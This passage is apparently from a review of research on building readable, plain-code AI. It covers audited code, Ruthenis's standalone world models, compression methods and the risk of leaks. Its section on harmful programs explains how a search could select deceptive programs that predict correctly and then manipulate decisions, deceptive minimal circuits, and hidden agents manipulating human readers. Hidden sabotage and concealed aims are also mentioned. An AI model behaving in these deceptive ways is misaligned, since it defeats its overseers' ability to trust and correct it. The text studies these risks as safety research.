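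These advances make it much easier to write and revise a large program, but they provide little evidence about whether a plain-code program for vision or language exists. Because code is easier to write, reviewing it becomes a larger share of the work.

### Concerns about constructability

Gédéon and Segerie are less sure that their method would be safe. The language model that writes the code comes from gradient training, so they would keep it isolated in a laboratory and release only the audited program. They list several concerns:

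- The plan needs an international agreement to keep powerful networks isolated, and laboratories might deploy them anyway.
- A system might hide its aims too deeply for reviewers to find. Gédéon and Segerie assume that people overestimate this risk, but they call the assumption a working hypothesis.
- Somebody could leak the code, and a transparent system is still dangerous in the wrong hands.
- Plain code might run so fast, or learn from so little data, that it speeds up AI progress and allows systems to improve themselves.
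- The code might pursue the wrong goal, such as "go to the right" instead of "reach the coin". They expect reviews and simulations to catch this.

Readable code can also hide harmful behaviour, because a skilled programmer can disguise sabotage as an innocent mistake.

Gédéon and Segerie therefore prefer many narrow programs to one general agent. For example, a household robot could have code for loading a dishwasher but no code for attacking people. They also consider a more ambitious plan, in which one generation of GPT writes a stronger successor in plain code. They rate this plan as feasible but unsafe. They think taking GPT-5 apart gradually, with a lot of human guidance, would be fairly safe but very hard.

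### Standalone world models

Thane Ruthenis wants the code to come from compression. Ruthenis (2025), in *Research Agenda*, proposes a process that turns a large body of data into a symbolic world model with no agent attached. People could then use the model to find out, for example, how to enhance adult intelligence or how to read neural networks. He expects reading it to be like learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at once. He gives five justifications:

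1. People understand complicated things by dividing them into parts, in steps simple enough to fit into working memory. The world must therefore have a structure that allows this.
2. A hierarchy of concepts that never records the same information twice is also the shortest exact description of the data. A powerful enough compressor will find it.
3. If the compressor measures length in Python, it has to define any unfamiliar concepts in Python. The shortest definitions build on one another in small steps that a person can follow. A neural network would be an expensive definition, because every weight adds to the length.
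4. Human minds build such models with a reasonable amount of computation. Translating a model into Python adds only the fixed cost of an interpreter.
5. Earlier symbolic systems failed because they searched through symbolic models directly, which is inefficient. The new process may work in any way, as long as its output is symbolic.

He concludes that a small group could develop the theory and engineers could then build the system, perhaps within three to five years.

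Ruthenis divides the work into three subproblems. The table gives the status he reported in September 2025.

| Subproblem | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction-learning | find the high-level concept that a fixed set of measurements has in common | well-developed theory, apparently very tractable |
| Truesight | recognise a known concept when it appears in different measurements | clear idea, not yet formal |
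| Dataset-assembly | divide raw data into examples of the same structure | hardly begun |

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 1*, also by Ruthenis, describes the abstraction-learning method. It uses entropy, the average number of bits needed to describe a variable. For two variables,

H(X, Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − I(X; Y)

where I(X; Y) is the information they share. If descriptions of a toy car and a construction set take 60 bits each and have 20 bits in common, storing the common part once gives a total of 100 bits instead of 120. The common part describes what it is to be a toy. The method goes through every group of variables, stores what all the members share, and removes anything that it has already stored for a larger group.

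A set of 30 variables has about a billion subsets, and a set of 100 has more than 10³⁰, so a practical version needs some way to choose which ones to try. The method also has trouble with information that exists only in combinations of variables. For example, if a third variable records whether two random bits differ, neither bit alone gives any information about it, so the method stores all three, although two would be enough. Ruthenis admits that the result is therefore not the shortest description. He suggests that the extra bit may describe the system's structure rather than its contents, but he isn't sure.

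*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* uses a glider in the Game of Life as its main example of why truesight is necessary. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and a glider is a small pattern that moves diagonally across it. Because the cells that make up the glider keep changing, a method that looks for concepts in fixed cells will miss it.

*Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 3* acknowledges that the tasks depend on each other. A system needs examples of the same thing to learn a concept, but it needs the concept to recognise those examples. Ruthenis wants a process that learns the concept and finds the examples together, but he has only preliminary ideas about how to build one.

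### Human understanding as evidence

Ruthenis relies heavily on human minds as proof that a readable world model can exist. One critic answered that most of what people know isn't readable even to them. Someone who types quickly can't explain how, and almost everybody can see but few can paint. People speak grammatically for years before anyone teaches them the rules.

Ruthenis replied that concepts such as "cat", "tree" and "grammar" are readable parts of a person's world model, and that all of science and technology consists of such concepts. The critic pointed out that science is a joint effort, so it can accumulate only the steps that people can explain to each other. A scientist's sense of which problem to pursue often stays unexplained. The critic guessed, with great uncertainty, that if GPT-10 yielded a world model as readable as a person's own, it would be about as useful as GPT-6.

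The human example therefore shows that people can put a great deal of knowledge into words, but not that this knowledge is enough on its own. For example, a chemist needs to be able to recognise a flask as well as understand what is written in a textbook.

Byrnes raises another difficulty in the comments on *Research Agenda*. A system could keep learning about wrinkles in shirts forever, for example, so something has to decide which knowledge is worth having. He thinks only an agent that wants something can make that decision. Ruthenis answers that the designers could choose the data and a human operator could supply the goals.

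### Whether the shortest description has readable levels

Even if the world has a hierarchy of concepts, the shortest description of it may not use that hierarchy. A commenter on *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 4* pointed out that simple laws of physics and an initial state are enough to generate the whole history of the universe. Adding cells, animals or economies would only make that description longer. Running this description as a program would take an enormous amount of computation, but Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time.

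Ruthenis conceded the point after several attempts to answer it and paid the commenter $20 from a fund he had set up for useful criticism. He then tried to repair his argument. If an initial state consists of numbers with endless digits, predicting further ahead requires more and more of those digits. At some point, describing later events, such as the rise of a species, and inferring the digits from them may take fewer bits than listing the digits directly. He later compared the missing digits to random noise that constantly enters the system. The commenter found this unconvincing, because it would make the simplicity of the basic laws surprising. A compressor with a time limit might need high-level concepts anyway, because it wouldn't have time to simulate every particle.

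Another commenter cited Legg's theorem that very general predictors have to be long. Ruthenis replied that a long text can still be readable. Nobody can hold all of Wikipedia in mind, but a reader can find the right article and understand it. This reply addresses length, but a compressor would remove the redundancy that makes Wikipedia easy to read. Ruthenis expects some of the code to be over-compressed and obscure, but thinks practical adjustments could make it clearer.

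### The interpreter and the search

Ruthenis is right that an interpreter adds only a fixed number of bits, but this doesn't guarantee that the shortest program is readable. Suppose a compressor can define an obscure language in 100 kilobytes and save a megabyte by writing the world model in it. The shortest Python program then consists of the interpreter followed by a megabyte or more in the obscure language. The result is readable only if that language has a short definition in small, understandable steps, so the argument still depends on the world having the right structure.

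An interpreter adds a fixed number of bits to a program's length, but the computation it adds usually grows with the program's running time, because it slows down every step. Finding the interpreter is a separate problem. In a blind search, a 100-kilobyte interpreter would multiply the work by 2⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. Ruthenis argues that language models already learn roughly the right structure, so a translator would take about the same amount of work for a model of any size. Attempts to extract programs from networks have so far worked mainly on small networks and simple tasks.

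One commenter on *Research Agenda* thought the plan would require a revolution in program induction, the inference of programs from data, or even a complete solution to it. Ruthenis answered that difficulty depends on the approach, just as travelling at 120 kilometres per hour might have looked like a horse-breeding problem before cars existed. The commenter replied that program induction researchers already use neural networks and hierarchies of concepts, as in DreamCoder, and asked what Ruthenis could add. Ruthenis moved his answer to private messages, so it isn't public.

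As of late March 2026, Ruthenis had published no new posts on his LessWrong page since the fourth part of the series in September 2025. The work may have continued in private, because he had said that nobody should publish details of powerful compression algorithms. Related work continues on natural latents, John Wentworth and David Lorell's formal account of the information that different parts of a system share. *The Plan*, a progress report for 2025, warns that brute-force trial and error rarely works unless a theory has already narrowed the search.

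### Modular induction

In December 2025, another researcher published several attempts to define a compressor that produces separate, understandable concepts, a goal the researcher calls modular induction. The researcher simplified the problem by assuming unlimited computation and an unchanging world in which every cell or atom is visible, but none of the attempts fully succeeded.

The simplest attempt is to look for exact repetitions. In the Game of Life, a "beehive" is a small pattern that stays the same from step to step. The compressor stores one beehive and replaces every copy with a pointer to it. This may work for beehives, but it doesn't work for oak trees, because no two have the same arrangement of atoms.

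A more flexible attempt stores a prototype P and describes how each object Iᵢ differs from it. The cost of one concept is

K(P) + Σ [K(Iᵢ | P) + cᵢ]

where K(Iᵢ | P) is the length of the shortest program that turns the prototype into the object, and cᵢ covers details such as its position. The cheapest solution turns out to have a single prototype, which is the entire world. One program that generates everything can share more code than several separate programs, so dividing the world into concepts never lowers the cost.

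The researcher then replaced prototypes with a hierarchy of functions, each with a limit on its complexity. A function for trees could use a simpler function for leaves without its complexity being counted again. But one function might be a Python interpreter, and its input could then be a single program that generates the whole world. A lower limit on complexity would exclude such an interpreter, but several functions could probably combine to form one. A limit on the length of inputs would also exclude parts of the world that are too interconnected to divide.

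These failures are evidence against the claim that minimising length is enough to make a compressor find readable concepts. One commenter replied that the single large program would probably contain reusable parts anyway, and that researchers could look for them afterwards, as they do in neural networks. The researcher suspects the answer may involve discarding uninteresting detail instead of compressing everything.

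*What program structures enable efficient induction?* considers judging a world model by how quickly it adapts to new environments. In Solomonoff induction, the shortest program that fits the data can be completely different after one new observation. People usually modify the model they already have, which is easier if each part affects only a few others.

### Harmful programs selected by search

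A powerful search might find a program that passes every test because the program is pursuing a goal of its own. In 2016, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how this could happen in Solomonoff induction:

1. Some short programs simulate entire universes with simple laws, and intelligent life evolves in a few of them.
2. Its members could work out that someone elsewhere may use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions.
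3. They could arrange for the output of their universe to match that person's data, and so gain influence over the predictions.
4. They could predict correctly until an important decision, then give whatever prediction serves their own aims.

An honest program would have to specify the laws of our universe and the location of the camera or sensor that supplies the data. Christiano argued that the manipulative program might be shorter. If it were 20 bits shorter, it would have about a million times the weight, and no earlier data would distinguish the two.

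No practical search could run such a program, because simulating a civilisation takes too long. A fixed time limit would exclude it, but Levin's measure might not, because it adds few bits for a long computation.

In 2018, Christiano asked whether a similar problem could affect the smallest circuit that solves a task. A circuit is a network of logic gates, each used once, so its size limits both the length of its description and the amount of computation it performs. Suppose a circuit first reasons about whether predicting well serves its goals and concludes that it does. Replacing this reasoning with the answer "yes" would give a smaller circuit that always tries to predict well. This suggests that the smallest circuit would have no hidden goals. But in 2019, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, constructed tasks for which the smallest circuit is deceptive by his definition. His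 construction shows that the problem is possible but does not establish that it is common. A real search would also rarely find the smallest circuit, so even a proof that smallest circuits are safe would provide little evidence about the circuits it does find.

These arguments matter for a detailed model of a world that contains people, but not for a three-line MountainCar policy, which is too short to contain plans about its designers. A commenter on *Research Agenda* warned that predicting such a world means modelling its agents, and that some of these agents might suspect they are in a simulation and act on it. Ruthenis calls this one of the main dangers of his plan. He suggests using only data about physics or biology, and a model that predicts the outcome of a situation without simulating each person's thoughts. The commenter doubted that anyone could remove all traces of agents from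 the data, because people decide what to observe and record.

Reading the model before running it would help only if the text were safe to read. Ruthenis considers the possibility that a misaligned agent in the model could manipulate its human readers. Byrnes thinks an agent is very unlikely to be hiding inside a world model. In the comments on *Goal*, he says researchers should first worry about a complete AI system whose planner works as designed and produces a plan to wipe out humanity.

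Another proposal assumes that the search is safe. An existing AI would look for toy agents, each a few pages of code, that behave correctly in many small grid worlds. For example, an agent might have to increase the number of real blue blocks without being fooled by mirror reflections. People would then read the code, hoping to find a general principle. If the search might select programs with aims of their own, people would need to solve that problem before they could use this method to study it.

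### Ease of copying a compact recipe

In *Goal*, Mayer proposes that people work out a learner's fixed algorithms themselves, because he thinks nobody can reason properly about a system produced by gradient training. He concludes that people would then understand the learner well enough to give it one decisive task, such as uploading a human mind, and to restrict what its world model contains.

Byrnes objects that success could make the world less safe. He expects that Mayer's approach, if it worked, would need far less computation than language models, probably by orders of magnitude. He thinks a single consumer graphics card could be enough to run a human-level system. Many people and organisations could then run one, and governments would find it much harder to control such systems. He also expects efficient algorithms to shorten the period in which AI systems are only moderately capable,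 leaving less time to learn from their mistakes.

A short program is also hard to keep secret. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, copying a terabyte of weights takes about 22 hours, while copying a 125-kilobyte program takes a hundredth of a second. Someone could even memorise the program's main ideas. The danger of a leak also depends on how much computation and data the program needs. AIXItl is short and public, but it needs too much computation for anyone to run. If a short learner needed thousands of processors and a vast amount of data, most people who copied it still couldn't use it. Byrnes's objection applies to a program that is both compact and efficient, which is what researchers hope to find.

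Mayer agrees that publishing working code would be disastrous and says that ideally nobody should even run it before knowing how to steer it. He still thinks understanding the algorithms would make alignment easier, for instance by letting designers limit how far ahead a planner searches. Byrnes replies that nobody knows how much planning is safe, and that a harmful plan may take fewer steps than the intended one.

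Ruthenis faces the same problem, because others could attach a planner to his world model. He would share dangerous details only with people who understand the risks, and he notes that companies can keep secrets. A commenter replied that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have given similar assurances when they started.
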